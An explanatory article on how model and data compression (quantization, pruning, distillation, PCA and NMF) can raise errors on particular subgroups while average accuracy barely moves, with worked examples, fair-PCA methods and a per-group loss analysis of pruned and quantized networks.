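# How compressing models and data affects errors on subgroups

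## How compression works and why an average can hide a subgroup's errors

In machine learning, compression means making data or a model smaller by discarding or approximating part of it. Developers compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, get faster responses and use less power. Analysts compress data to make it easier to store, plot or train on. Both usually judge the result by its average accuracy, the share of all test cases that the system answers correctly, which often barely changes at moderate levels of compression. But the discarded information can matter far more for some subgroups of the data than for others. Errors on these subgroups, which may be demographic groups, languages or rare kinds of example, can rise sharply while the average stays about the same.

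### The main methods

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data by replacing the many measurements of each item with a few new ones, called components, each a weighted sum of the originals. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across the items. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) analyze 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each. The first component, roughly overall size, accounts for 78.8% of the variation, and the second, an aspect of shape, for 16.7%, so two numbers per tooth keep over 95% of the variation. That percentage is for all 88 teeth together, which probably came from more than one species, and PCA does not measure how well the two numbers represent each species.

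The other methods mostly concern neural networks. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), a survey for practitioners, lists quantization, pruning and distillation as the most common ways to shrink large language models.

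Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. In the simplest method, which Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) describe in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, a program divides every weight by the same step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, so the step is the largest weight divided by 7. For the weights 0.70, −0.31 and 0.04, the step is 0.10 and the stored integers are 7, −3 and 0, so the network then computes with 0.70, −0.30 and 0.00. If the largest weight were 7.0, the step would be 1 and the other two weights would both round to zero. To limit this problem, developers often give each column of weights, or each block of 128, its own step.

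Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of the usual 16 halves the memory the weights take up, and using 4 bits cuts it to nearly a quarter. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion weights, which would fill about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits each, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a 2.8-trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also lists 4-bit weights.

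Developers can quantize a finished model (post-training quantization) or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it (quantization-aware training, which Moonshot used). Quantization-aware training takes more work but tends to lose less accuracy. Some post-training methods run a small sample of inputs, called calibration data, through the model to determine what to preserve. Marchisio and colleagues used 128 English samples for two such methods, although the models they were compressing handle many languages.

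Pruning sets some of the weights to zero or removes whole neurons or layers. The simplest rule drops the weights closest to zero. At 50% sparsity, meaning that half the weights become zero, this rule turns 0.70, −0.31, 0.04 and −0.02 into 0.70, −0.31, 0 and 0. Kamal and Talbert (2025) point out in *Downsized and Compromised?* that a zero in 32-bit format still occupies 32 bits, so setting weights to zero may save little space. Pruning shrank one of their small networks from 0.25 to 0.24 megabytes, while 8-bit quantization shrank it to 0.03. Pruning helps more when software or hardware skips the zeros, or when developers remove whole layers.

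Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Suppose a photograph is labeled "husky". The teacher's output might be 70% husky, 25% wolf and 5% cat, and the student trains to match all three numbers, so it learns that huskies look like wolves. Often the teacher's output puts nearly all the probability on one class, which adds little to the label, so developers soften the output by spreading the probabilities more evenly before the student trains. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

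Dataset distillation shares the name but compresses training data. It replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one, which an algorithm adjusts until a model trained on it performs almost as well as one trained on the original. For example, it could replace 50,000 photographs in ten classes with 100 synthetic images, ten per class. Training on the smaller set takes less computation, which is especially useful to someone who has to train many models. The risk for subgroups is that ten images may not represent every variety of a class.

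Developers often combine methods, for instance by distilling a model and then quantizing it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that the order matters, because each step can change which functions the model can represent, and therefore which settings are best for the next step.

### The arithmetic of an average

Average error is a weighted mean. Each subgroup's error rate counts in proportion to the subgroup's share of the test set:

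average error = (share of group 1 × error of group 1) + (share of group 2 × error of group 2) + …

Suppose a test has 10,000 cases, and 200 of them (2%) belong to one subgroup. Before compression, the model gets 10% of the subgroup's cases wrong and 5.0% of everyone else's. That is 20 errors plus 490, for an overall error rate of 5.1%. After compression, the subgroup's error rate is 30% and everyone else's is 4.9%. That is 60 errors plus about 480, for an overall rate of 5.4%. The subgroup's error rate has tripled, but the overall rate has risen by only 0.3 percentage points. A developer who had decided beforehand to accept a rise of up to half a point would release this model.

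The average hides the subgroup's errors mainly because the subgroup is a small share of the cases. Each extra point of error in the subgroup raises the average by only 0.02 points, and even if the compressed model failed on all 200 subgroup cases, the average error would reach only 6.8%. The subgroup's 40 additional errors are also partly offset because the model made about 10 fewer errors on the other cases.

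One partial fix is to give every group equal weight. In the example, the unweighted mean of the two error rates rises from 7.5% to about 17.5%, which is hard to miss. *FairLRF* (2025), which tests a compression method meant to reduce unfairness, takes this approach. It omits overall accuracy, which can mislead on highly imbalanced data, and reports each group's precision (the share of a model's positive predictions that are right), along with the unweighted mean and the difference between groups. This mean is noisier than the overall figure because the 200 cases in the small group count for as much as the 9,800 in the large one.

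The same arithmetic applies to types of task. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods for language models, includes a pruned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that kept 83.66% of the original's score on knowledge tests but 40.15% on reasoning tests. An average over mostly knowledge questions would make the pruned model look much better than an average over mostly reasoning questions.

Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. In Kamal and Talbert's tests on job applicant data, the original, quantized and pruned networks all had a mean accuracy of 0.778. Yet the quantized network disagreed with the original on about 3% of applicants, and in 8 of 10 runs the changed answers went towards one outcome more often than chance would explain. In language models, a response flip is a change in the model's answer to the same question after compression. Flips from wrong to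 right and from right to wrong cancel out in the average, but they may affect different people.

### Levels, changes and gaps

Once researchers break results down by subgroup, they still have to choose what to report. A group's error level is the share of its cases that the model gets wrong. The absolute change is the error after compression minus the error before, in percentage points. The relative change divides that difference by the starting error. The last two can point to different groups as the one harmed, as with these two invented groups:

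| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error before compression | 2% | 20% |
| Error after compression | 6% | 30% |
| Absolute change in error | +4 points | +10 points |
| Relative change in error | +200% | +50% |
| Relative change in accuracy | −4.1% | −12.5% |

Compression harmed group B more in absolute terms, giving wrong answers to ten more people in every hundred, compared with four more in group A. Measured by the relative change in errors, it harmed group A more, because that group's error rate tripled. Measured by the relative change in correct answers, it again harmed group B more. *Race and Mortality Revisited*, an essay on health statistics, makes the general point that the absolute difference is the same whether one counts successes or failures, but the relative difference depends on which is counted.

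Papers on compression report changes in performance in different ways. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) reports relative changes in error rates. Marchisio and colleagues report relative changes in scores, so a 6.5-point fall on a mathematics test, from 49.8 to 43.3, appears as a 13.1% drop. Readers cannot compare such figures without the starting values. Relative changes also become unstable when the starting error rate is very small, because a rate of 0.1% triples if the model gets two more cases in a thousand wrong.

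The gap between groups can also be measured in absolute or relative terms, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the table, the gap widens from 18 to 24 points, but the ratio of group B's error to group A's falls from ten to five. Public health researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) reports that between 1950 and 1988 the difference between Black and White infant death rates in the United States shrank from 17.1 to 9.1 per 1,000 births, while the Black rate went from 64% above the White rate to 107% above it. The paper advises looking at both measures. For a compressed model, the absolute change is the better guide to how many people a release would affect, and the relative change can flag a group whose errors used to be rare.

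A subgroup can have the highest accuracy after compression and still have lost a larger proportion of its original accuracy than other subgroups. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) sorted factual questions by how well known their subjects are. Unless they collapsed outright, the compressed models still did best on questions about famous subjects. On one of the two test sets, however, accuracy fell by a larger proportion on those questions than on questions about obscure subjects.

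Stereotype scores measure something different from error rates, although studies often print them side by side. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) uses 13 test sets, several with their own scoring rules. In one, the model chooses among a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation of a text. Where the ideal is an even split between the first two, a lower score is not always better. Wu and colleagues count how often a model rates the stereotypical answer above the alternative. With one 3-bit quantization method, this share rose by about 6 points on items about men and fell by about 4 on items about women, so the overall change was near zero. Neither shift means that the model gave more wrong answers about men or women.

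### What was there before compression

A compressed model may make many errors on a group because the original model already did. Hooker and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and before any pruning it missed 62.65% of blond men and 19.09% of blond women. The effect of compression is the change from those error rates, which a study cannot measure if it tests only the compressed model.

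*Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) reports error gaps for a teacher model and the student distilled from it, both classifying people in census data. The gap is the largest difference between groups in true-positive or false-positive rate. Across racial groups it was 0.431 for the teacher and 0.490 for the student, so most of the disparity was already there and distillation widened it. The gap between the sexes narrowed from 0.093 to 0.080. The student's true-positive rate was higher than the teacher's for every racial group, though by unequal amounts, so by that measure the wider gap left no group worse off. The racial figures are also fragile, because a group needed only 20 test cases to be included, and one changed answer among 20 moves a rate by five percentage points.

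*The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018) subtracts from each group's error the lowest error that a projection of the same size could achieve if it were fitted to that group alone. This separates the error that comes from sharing a projection with other groups from the error the group would have anyway.

Developers need to know whether compression caused a group's errors or the original model already made them. Storing weights with more bits or setting fewer of them to zero might reduce errors caused by compression, but it will not fix those already in the original. If a phone could never hold the original model, the realistic alternative to a compressed model is a small model trained from scratch, which may be worse for everyone. If a developer releases only the quantized version, outsiders cannot compare it with the original.

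### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical analysis can prove that a compression method treats groups unequally under stated conditions, and explain why. Real models rarely meet those conditions exactly, so developers cannot use the analysis to predict how many more wrong answers a particular language model will give after compression.

Those numbers come from controlled experiments, in which researchers keep the training data and the test fixed, change only the compression and compare the results. They can then attribute a difference to compression, at least for the models and tests they used. The main difficulty is random variation. Two networks trained the same way disagree on some cases even without compression, so Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models at every compression level. Small subgroups add to the problem. If a subgroup has 200 cases and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate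 will typically be off by about two percentage points, so a rise to 30% would be obvious but a rise to 12% could be due to chance.

Automatic tests also measure only what a program can score. Marchisio and colleagues had native-level speakers compare answers from original and quantized models, and the raters reported much more damage than the benchmarks showed. Human ratings come closer to what users experience, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and each of the study's two prompt sets had only 150 prompts per language.

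To test a remedy, researchers change the compression method and check whether the harmed group does better and what the other groups lose. If the remedy works, developers can use it, but the result only moderately supports the theory behind it, because the remedy may work for some other reason.

Only observation of systems in use can show that compression has hurt people, but this evidence is the hardest to interpret. A company that switches to a smaller model may change the training data, instructions and safety filters at the same time, and outsiders seldom learn how the uncompressed model would have performed for the same users.

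## PCA: why one projection reconstructs some groups worse than others

PCA's reconstruction error has an exact formula, which holds for each group as well as for the whole data set. We can use it to explain how the projection with the lowest average error can leave one group with a much larger error than another.

### Deriving a group's error

Suppose each item in a data set has n measurements, shifted so that every measurement averages zero. To compress the data to d numbers per item, PCA picks d perpendicular directions and keeps each point's position along them. Let W be the matrix whose columns are unit vectors in these directions. A point x becomes the d numbers Wᵀx, and the closest reconstruction of x from those numbers is Px, where P = WWᵀ. P is a projection of rank d, so all the reconstructed points lie in the same d-dimensional subspace.

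The discarded part, x − Px, is at right angles to the part that PCA keeps, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖x‖² = ‖Px‖² + ‖x − Px‖²

Averaging over all the points turns this into

total variance = captured variance + reconstruction error

where the reconstruction error is the average squared distance between the points and their reconstructions. The total variance does not depend on the projection, so the projection with the least error is the one that captures the most variance. Its directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix with the d largest eigenvalues, which standard software finds quickly.

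The same argument works if one averages over the members of a single group g:

error of g = total variance of g − captured variance of g = tr(Σg) − tr(PΣg)

Here Σg is the group's covariance matrix and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. A group has a large error if it varies a lot along the directions that PCA discards. PCA chooses those directions from the covariance matrix of the whole data set. If the groups have the same center, that matrix is the average of the groups' matrices, weighted by size. A group has little influence on the choice if it is small or if its measurements vary less than those of other groups. Even a large group can have a large error if it varies in different directions from the other groups.

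### An example with two groups

In a simple example, two groups of equal size have two measurements per person, horizontal and vertical, which are uncorrelated within each group. Group A has a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. Group B has a variance of 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. The task is to reduce each person's two measurements to one number.

The combined data have a variance of 2.5 horizontally and 2 vertically, so PCA keeps the horizontal axis. Group A then has an error of 1 and group B an error of 3. Their average, 2, is the lowest possible with a single axis. B's error would have been 1 if PCA had kept the vertical axis.

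Tilting the axis gives a compromise. If c is the squared cosine of the angle between the axis and the horizontal, the errors are

error of A = 4 − 3c

error of B = 1 + 2c

average error = 2.5 − 0.5c

PCA sets c to 1. At c = 0.6, a tilt of about 39 degrees, both groups have an error of 2.2. B's error falls by 0.8 and A's rises by 1.2, so the average rises from 2.0 to 2.2. A group's reconstruction loss is its error minus the lowest error it could have with its own axis, which is 1 for both groups. PCA gives A a loss of 0 and B a loss of 2, while the tilted axis gives each a loss of 1.2.

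The groups are the same size, so the gap does not come from a shortage of data on B. Weighting B more heavily would not produce the compromise either, because PCA keeps the horizontal axis until B makes up 60% of the total weight and then switches to the vertical one, which gives A an error of 4 and B an error of 1. Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, show that ordinary sampling can cause the same switch. They simulated two groups that vary along perpendicular axes by nearly equal amounts and ran PCA on repeated samples from the same population. PCA usually kept whichever axis had slightly more variance in that sample, so the group it reconstructed poorly changed from sample to sample.

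### Gaps in real data

Samadi and colleagues looked for such gaps in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face photographs. When they compressed the images from 1,764 pixels (42 × 42) to 20 dimensions, women's faces had a higher average error than men's, and the gap was as large as 10% of the total reconstruction error. The gap remained when they averaged over 20 samples of 1,000 faces in which men and women were equally likely to appear, so it was not simply a result of having more photographs of one sex.

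A gap in error could still mean only that women's photographs vary more and are harder to compress by any method. Tantipongpipat and colleagues ruled this out by calculating each sex's reconstruction loss, the extra error that comes from sharing a projection, on the same photographs. Women's loss was about 5 to 10 times men's, although the errors differed by only about 10%. Most of the error at 20 dimensions was unavoidable for both sexes.

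Samadi and colleagues' other data set, Default Credit, holds records of credit card clients. PCA reconstructed the records of less educated clients worse than those of more educated clients. The gap disappears at 21 dimensions, where PCA no longer discards anything.

Which group PCA reconstructs worse can also depend on how the data was prepared, so a result found with one method may not hold for another. *Closing the Gap in the Trade-off between Fair Representations and Accuracy* (2024) compares two ways of turning a document into a single vector: averaging the vectors of its words, or taking the most extreme value in each coordinate. On one data set, averaging gave one gender a consistently lower error, while extreme values gave both genders the same error. On a collection of Hindi legal documents, those relating to Muslims had the lower error with extreme values, but when word vectors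 were averaged, those relating to Hindus had the lower error on average.

### Why fair PCA compares losses instead of errors

Samadi and colleagues define fair PCA as the projection that minimizes the larger of the two groups' average losses. They require one projection for both groups. Separate projections would avoid the trade-off, but using different models for different groups raises legal and ethical concerns.

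Minimizing the larger error instead of the larger loss can harm one group without helping the other. Suppose group C has a variance of 3 in both directions, and group D has a variance of 2 horizontally and 0 vertically. Any single axis gives C an error of 3. The horizontal axis gives D an error of 0, and the vertical axis gives D an error of 2. The larger error is 3 for every axis, so a program that minimizes it could choose the vertical axis, even though the horizontal axis is better for D. A program that minimizes the larger loss chooses the horizontal axis, which gives both groups a loss of 0.

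Minimizing the gap between the groups' errors is even worse. In this example, the gap is 3 with the horizontal axis and 1 with the vertical, so minimizing it means choosing the vertical axis, which makes D's reconstruction much worse and doesn't improve C's. *Analysis of Trade-offs in Fair Principal Component Analysis Based on Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) measures fairness by this gap but gives equal importance to reducing total error, which limits the damage. *A novel approach for Fair Principal Component Analysis based on eigendecomposition* (Pelegrina and Duarte, 2022) also aims to reduce the gap.

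With two groups, the projection that minimizes the larger loss always gives both groups the same loss. Suppose this projection gave group A a larger loss than group B. A's loss would still be larger after a slight turn of the projection, so a slight turn that reduced A's loss would give a better projection. No better projection exists, so A's error must be at a local minimum. Every local minimum of PCA error is a global minimum, so A must already have its best possible projection and a loss of zero. But B's loss cannot be negative, so A's loss cannot be larger than B's.

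### The algorithm

Ordinary PCA has a ready formula for its solution and fair PCA does not. Samadi and colleagues find a solution in four steps:

1. Run PCA on each group separately to find the most variance that d dimensions could capture for it.
2. Solve a relaxed version of the problem. A true projection keeps d directions completely and drops the rest. The relaxed version can keep a fraction of a direction, as long as the fractions add up to no more than d. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization over matrices that computers can solve reliably because every local optimum is a global one. The program minimizes a number z, subject to each group's average loss being at most z.
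3. Hold the directions from step 2 fixed and choose the fractions again with a linear program, picking a solution at a corner of the allowed region. There are n fractions and z to determine, so at least n + 1 constraints must hold exactly at a corner. Only three of the constraints concern the two losses and the sum of the fractions. The others each require a fraction to be 0 or 1, so at most two fractions can lie strictly between.
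4. Replace each fraction f with 1 − √(1 − f) and multiply the data along that direction by the result. This shrinks the data by just enough for the losses to match those in the linear program.

If two fractions remain, they add up to 1 and leave d − 1 whole directions, for a total of d + 1 dimensions. The larger of the two groups' losses is then no higher than the lowest that any d-dimensional projection could achieve. Each additional group adds one loss constraint, which allows one more fraction, so k groups need at most d + k − 1 dimensions.

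In the example with groups A and B, step 2 might keep 0.6 of the horizontal direction and 0.4 of the vertical. Both groups would have a loss of 1.2, the same as with the tilted axis. But the output would have two numbers per person, as many as the original data, so nothing would be compressed. An extra dimension matters much less when the target is 20 dimensions.

The semidefinite program's running time grows roughly as n to the power 6.5, where n is the number of measurements, so doubling n makes it about 90 times slower. For their experiments, Samadi and colleagues instead ran ordinary PCA repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the group with the larger loss. They needed 10 to 20 rounds, which took under a minute on data with up to a thousand dimensions. For two groups, *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (2025) reduces the problem to a search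 over a single number.

On the face photographs, fair PCA gave men's and women's faces the same loss, roughly midway between their losses under ordinary PCA. This lowered the loss for women's faces and raised it for men's. The same pattern appeared in the credit data.

### Fewer extra dimensions, and harder problems with three groups

Tantipongpipat and colleagues proved that the extra dimension for two groups is unnecessary. For k groups, they need at most

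d + ⌊√(2k + 1/4) − 3/2⌋

dimensions, where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Number of groups | Extra dimensions, 2018 bound | Extra dimensions, 2019 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 |

The improvement comes from letting the partly kept directions rotate as well as changing their fractions. With f such directions, the older linear program could adjust only f numbers, whereas letting the directions mix gives f(f + 1)/2 numbers to adjust. At a corner solution, this count cannot exceed k, the number of constraints, so fewer partly kept directions can remain. With two groups, at most one remains, and it fits within the original d dimensions.

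The bound is a worst case. On credit records divided into four or six groups, and census records divided into five, almost every solution needed no extra dimensions, and the rest needed one. A user who cannot exceed a set number of dimensions can solve the problem for a smaller target, so that any extra dimensions still fit within the limit.

Some results for two groups do not hold for three. Tantipongpipat and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the best single axis leaves two groups with losses of about 1.30 and the third with about 0.34. Raising the third group's loss to match would help nobody. They also proved that finding the projection that maximizes the smallest captured variance across groups is NP-hard when the number of groups can grow, even for d = 1, so no known method solves all such problems efficiently. For a fixed number of groups and dimensions, an efficient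 method exists in theory, but its running time rises steeply with both.

### Hiding group membership instead

*Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* sorts fair PCA methods into two families. One equalizes how well the projection represents each group. The other makes the groups' compressed data look alike, so that nobody can infer a person's group from their compressed record.

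Olfat and Aswani (2018) take the second approach in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*. They train a classifier to guess group membership from the compressed data, then subtract its false positive rate from its true positive rate at the threshold that makes the difference largest. A value of 0 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. To lower this value, they add two constraints to PCA, which make the groups' averages match and their spreads similar after compression.

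They tested the method on 15 data sets, keeping five components each time. The table gives four of the results. They used linear classifiers to measure how detectable the groups were.

| Data set | Variance kept, ordinary PCA | Variance kept, both constraints | Detectability, ordinary PCA | Detectability, both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 11.4% | 5.3% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Recidivism | 56.3% | 39.3% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
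| Taiwanese credit | 45.5% | 20.1% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Wine quality | 50.2% | 10.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |

The constraints remove much more variance on some datasets than on others. On the recidivism data, matching the averages alone lowered detectability to 0.08 and kept 46.6% of the variance. Adding the constraint on spread removed another seven points of variance with no gain against linear classifiers. On the Taiwanese credit records, which Samadi and colleagues used in their experiments, the groups were already hard to tell apart, and the constraints removed more than half of the captured variance for a small improvement. More flexible classifiers could also detect some group differences that linear ones missed. On the adult income data, their detectability score reached 0.15 with both constraints in place.

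The two families have different goals and give different answers even for groups A and B. If both groups have the same average, hiding membership requires equal variance along the chosen axis, which happens at c = 0.4, not 0.6. Tantipongpipat and colleagues also consider maximizing the smaller captured variance, or maximizing the product of the captured variances, a rule that economists use for dividing goods.

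| Goal | c | Error of A | Error of B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error (ordinary PCA) | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Smallest value of the larger loss | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Largest product of captured variances | 0.58 | 2.25 | 2.17 | 2.21 |
| Largest value of the smaller captured variance | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Equal variance, to hide membership | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

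Three of these goals leave A with a larger error than B, reversing the original disparity. A developer who asks for "fair PCA" therefore has to specify which goal they mean.

### A penalty in place of a strict rule

Fair PCA as Samadi and colleagues define it looks only at the group with the larger loss and ignores the average. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, combine the two by minimizing

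average error + λ × largest group loss

They call the loss "regret" but define it the same way. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary PCA, and increasing λ puts more weight on the worst-off group.

The main theorem concerns small values of λ. Ordinary PCA minimizes average error, and the error curve is flat at its minimum, so a small rotation of the projection barely changes the average. The worst group's loss is usually not flat at that point, so the same rotation can reduce it noticeably. Halving a small rotation cuts the worst group's improvement by about half, but it cuts the increase in average error to about a quarter.

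The example with groups A and B is one exception. B's two measurements are uncorrelated, so B's loss is also flat at the horizontal axis. From the start, each unit of reduction in B's loss adds 0.25 units to the average error. The best axis therefore does not move while λ is below 0.25, and it jumps to c = 0.6 once λ is above 0.25. Xu and colleagues prove that such a range of λ with no movement occurs exactly when some weighted combination of the worst-off groups' covariances does not link the directions that PCA keeps with those it discards.

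A test of the method used activity records from 6,055 people in a United States health survey. Each record had 288 measurements, one for every five minutes of the day, which were compressed to two numbers. Ordinary PCA represented people aged 6 to 17 worst. With λ at 0.1, the largest loss on records not used in the fitting fell by a median of 18.5%, while the average error rose by only 0.053%. Results improved in 29 of 30 random splits of the data.

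| Age group | Loss, ordinary PCA | Loss, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–17 | 291.3 | 237.1 |
| 18–39 | 150.5 | 179.0 |
| 40–64 | 84.7 | 108.1 |
| 65 and over | 132.3 | 149.9 |

Three of the four groups did worse, although average error rose only slightly. The loss for people aged 40 to 64 went up by about a quarter. Their reconstructions were still the best of the four, so many people would accept this trade-off. Higher penalties brought little further improvement. At λ = 0.4 the largest loss fell by 24.9%, barely more than at 0.2, and average error rose by over three times as much as at 0.1.

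The method works less well on small samples, and the groups that need protection are often small. With few people in a group, the program partly fits the projection to chance features of the sample. On the survey data, the largest loss fell by 22.7% among the people used for fitting and by 18.5% among the others. In a simulation with 200 measurements and groups of 100 to 300 people, the largest loss fell by 25.5%. When Xu and colleagues tripled the group sizes, the largest loss fell by 39.3%, and the average error rose less than it had with the smaller groups.

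### Non-negative matrix factorization

The same problem occurs in other methods that fit one small set of components to all groups. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table of data as a sum of a few patterns, with no negative numbers. Analysts often use it to find topics in documents, because it can describe a document as, say, two parts politics and one part religion.

*Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Kassab, George and colleagues, 2024) adapts reconstruction loss to NMF. The method takes each group's error in the joint fit, subtracts the group's error when NMF runs on it alone, and divides by the overall magnitude of the group's data. It then minimizes the largest of these relative losses. NMF starts from random values and may not find the best solution, so the method estimates each group's own error by averaging several runs. A loss can therefore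 be negative if the joint fit happens to have a lower error than that average.

Their test on 1,500 messages from online discussion groups, covering six subjects, illustrates why loss matters. When NMF fitted 20 topics to all the messages together, every subject had a relative error of around 90%, which looks fair. When it ran on each subject separately, the errors ranged from about 70% to 85%. The 78 messages about items for sale had the lowest error when fitted alone and the highest in the joint model, so they had the largest loss from being fitted with the rest. The fairer method made the losses similar and gave the sale messages the lowest error again.

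On heart disease records split by sex, ordinary NMF gave the two groups similar errors with up to five patterns, but the smaller group (96 patients) generally had the larger loss. Equalizing the losses gave some patients larger errors than ordinary NMF had. Kassab and colleagues warn that this may not seem fairer if doctors use the results to predict disease. The more reliable of their two algorithms could take over an hour on the messages, while the faster one never took more than 129 seconds.

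### Whether reconstruction error leads to worse decisions

A compressed record can lose a lot of detail without changing any decision about the person, provided the decision doesn't depend on the discarded directions. But it may depend on exactly those directions. PCA cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the measurements, not the outcome someone later wants to predict.

Groups A and B show how far apart the two can be. Suppose the measurements follow a normal distribution, and a classifier has to say from the one remaining number whether a person's original measurement was above average. Its accuracy depends on the measurement in question:

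| Measurement the classifier needs | PCA axis, group A | PCA axis, group B | Equal-loss axis, group A | Equal-loss axis, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 100% | 100% | 88% | 70% |
| Vertical | 50% | 50% | 62% | 80% |

With the PCA axis, B's reconstruction error is three times A's, but the classifier is equally accurate for both groups on either task. With the equal-loss axis, the two groups have identical reconstruction errors and losses, but their accuracies differ by 18 points. If the decision depends on the horizontal measurement, fair PCA lowers accuracy for both groups, and more for B, even though it improves B's reconstruction.

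Reconstruction error still matters for two reasons. Samadi and colleagues point out that researchers often run PCA before they know how they will use the data, so they cannot make sure to keep the directions that will matter. Some people also use the compressed data directly, for instance to chart a population, and a chart that describes men better than women is a poor one even if nobody bases a decision on it. But if the task is known, a developer learns more by measuring each group's errors on that task.

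Few of these experiments did so. The tests by Samadi, Tantipongpipat, Kassab, Xu and their colleagues all measured reconstruction, and Xu and colleagues say that their criterion does not cover the fairness of later decisions. In *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis*, Kamani, Haddadpour and colleagues (2019) measured both reconstruction and later decisions. They trained a classifier on data compressed by ordinary PCA and by their own fair version, and the fair version sharply reduced the gap between two groups' true positive rates. On census records grouped by race, it also had almost the same reconstruction loss as ordinary PCA. This is evidence that the two kinds of error can change together, but not that they generally do, since the table above includes a case where they did not and a narrower gap can come partly from a lower rate in the group that was doing better.

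Hiding group membership has a more firmly established effect on decisions. Olfat and Aswani prove that if no classifier of a given type can detect group membership beyond some level, then no classifier of that type can give the two groups positive decisions at rates that differ by more than that level. This is because a classifier that approved many more loans for one group could be used to detect that group. However, the guarantee doesn't cover how often the decisions are right, so making them by lottery would fully satisfy it.

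They also tested the effect on clustering, using activity records from about 6,000 women. They compressed the records to five components and sorted the women into three clusters, as a health insurer might do to set prices. About 36% of the women were over 40. After ordinary PCA, the share over 40 was 43% in one cluster, 33% in another and 9% in the third, so an insurer that priced by cluster would have unintentionally charged partly by age. With both constraints, the shares were between 35.6% and 37.3%. They did not check whether the new clusters predict medical costs as well as the old ones.

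## Mathematical analysis of pruned and quantized networks

Researchers treat pruning and quantization as small changes to a neural network's weights, and approximate how those changes affect each group's error. PCA has a formula for each group's exact error, but neural networks do not, because each prediction depends on millions of weights in a complicated way.

### Excess loss

The analysis uses a network's loss instead of its error rate, because loss changes smoothly as the weights change. In classification, the loss on one case is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. If p is 0.99, the loss is 0.01, and if p is 0.5, the loss is 0.69. A group's loss is the average over its cases, and its excess loss is how much compression raises that average.

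Let w be the list of trained weights and δ the change that compression makes to them. In pruning, δ cancels the weights that become zero and leaves the others alone. In quantization, δ is the list of rounding errors. If δ is small, the excess loss of group a is approximately

gₐ·δ + ½ δᵀHₐδ

The gradient gₐ lists the slope of the group's loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian Hₐ is a table of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the weights change. The first term is therefore the effect of slope, and the second is the effect of curvature. Halving δ halves the first term and quarters the second. The approximation omits a remainder that shrinks faster than both, with the cube of δ's length.

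Developers of compression methods use the same expansion for the average loss, but they usually drop the first term. The standard reason, which *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) gives for its language model compression method, is that training has brought the loss close to a minimum, where the slope is negligible. That holds for the average loss, but the loss of each group can still have a steep slope.

### Slopes that cancel in the average

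Suppose group A makes up 90% of the training data and group B 10%. The average loss is 0.9 times A's loss plus 0.1 times B's, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of the two groups' gradients. At a minimum this sum is zero:

0.9 × gradient of A + 0.1 × gradient of B = 0

B's gradient is therefore nine times as long as A's and points in the opposite direction. If a small change to the weights lowers A's loss by 0.01 through slope alone, it raises B's by 0.09. The average loss doesn't change, because 0.9 × 0.01 equals 0.1 × 0.09.

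A network with one weight can illustrate this. Let A's loss be ½w² and B's be ½(w − 1)², so the best weight is 0 for A and 1 for B. Training on the combined data gives w = 0.1. Compression might prune this weight to 0 or round it up to 0.2.

| | Pruned to 0 | Trained weight, 0.1 | Rounded up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | 0 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Loss of B | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.320 |
| Average loss | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

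Pruning helps the majority and harms the minority, while rounding up does the reverse. The average rises by 0.005 in both cases, so it does not show which group was harmed. The expansion does not determine this either, because the answer depends on the direction of δ.

The usual pruning rule, which removes the smallest weights, may still favor the majority. In the example, the weight is close to zero because a larger one would suit only a tenth of the data. If the weights that best fit the two groups were swapped, training would give a weight of 0.9, and the rule would probably keep it. In real networks, a weight can also be small because no group's predictions depend on it.

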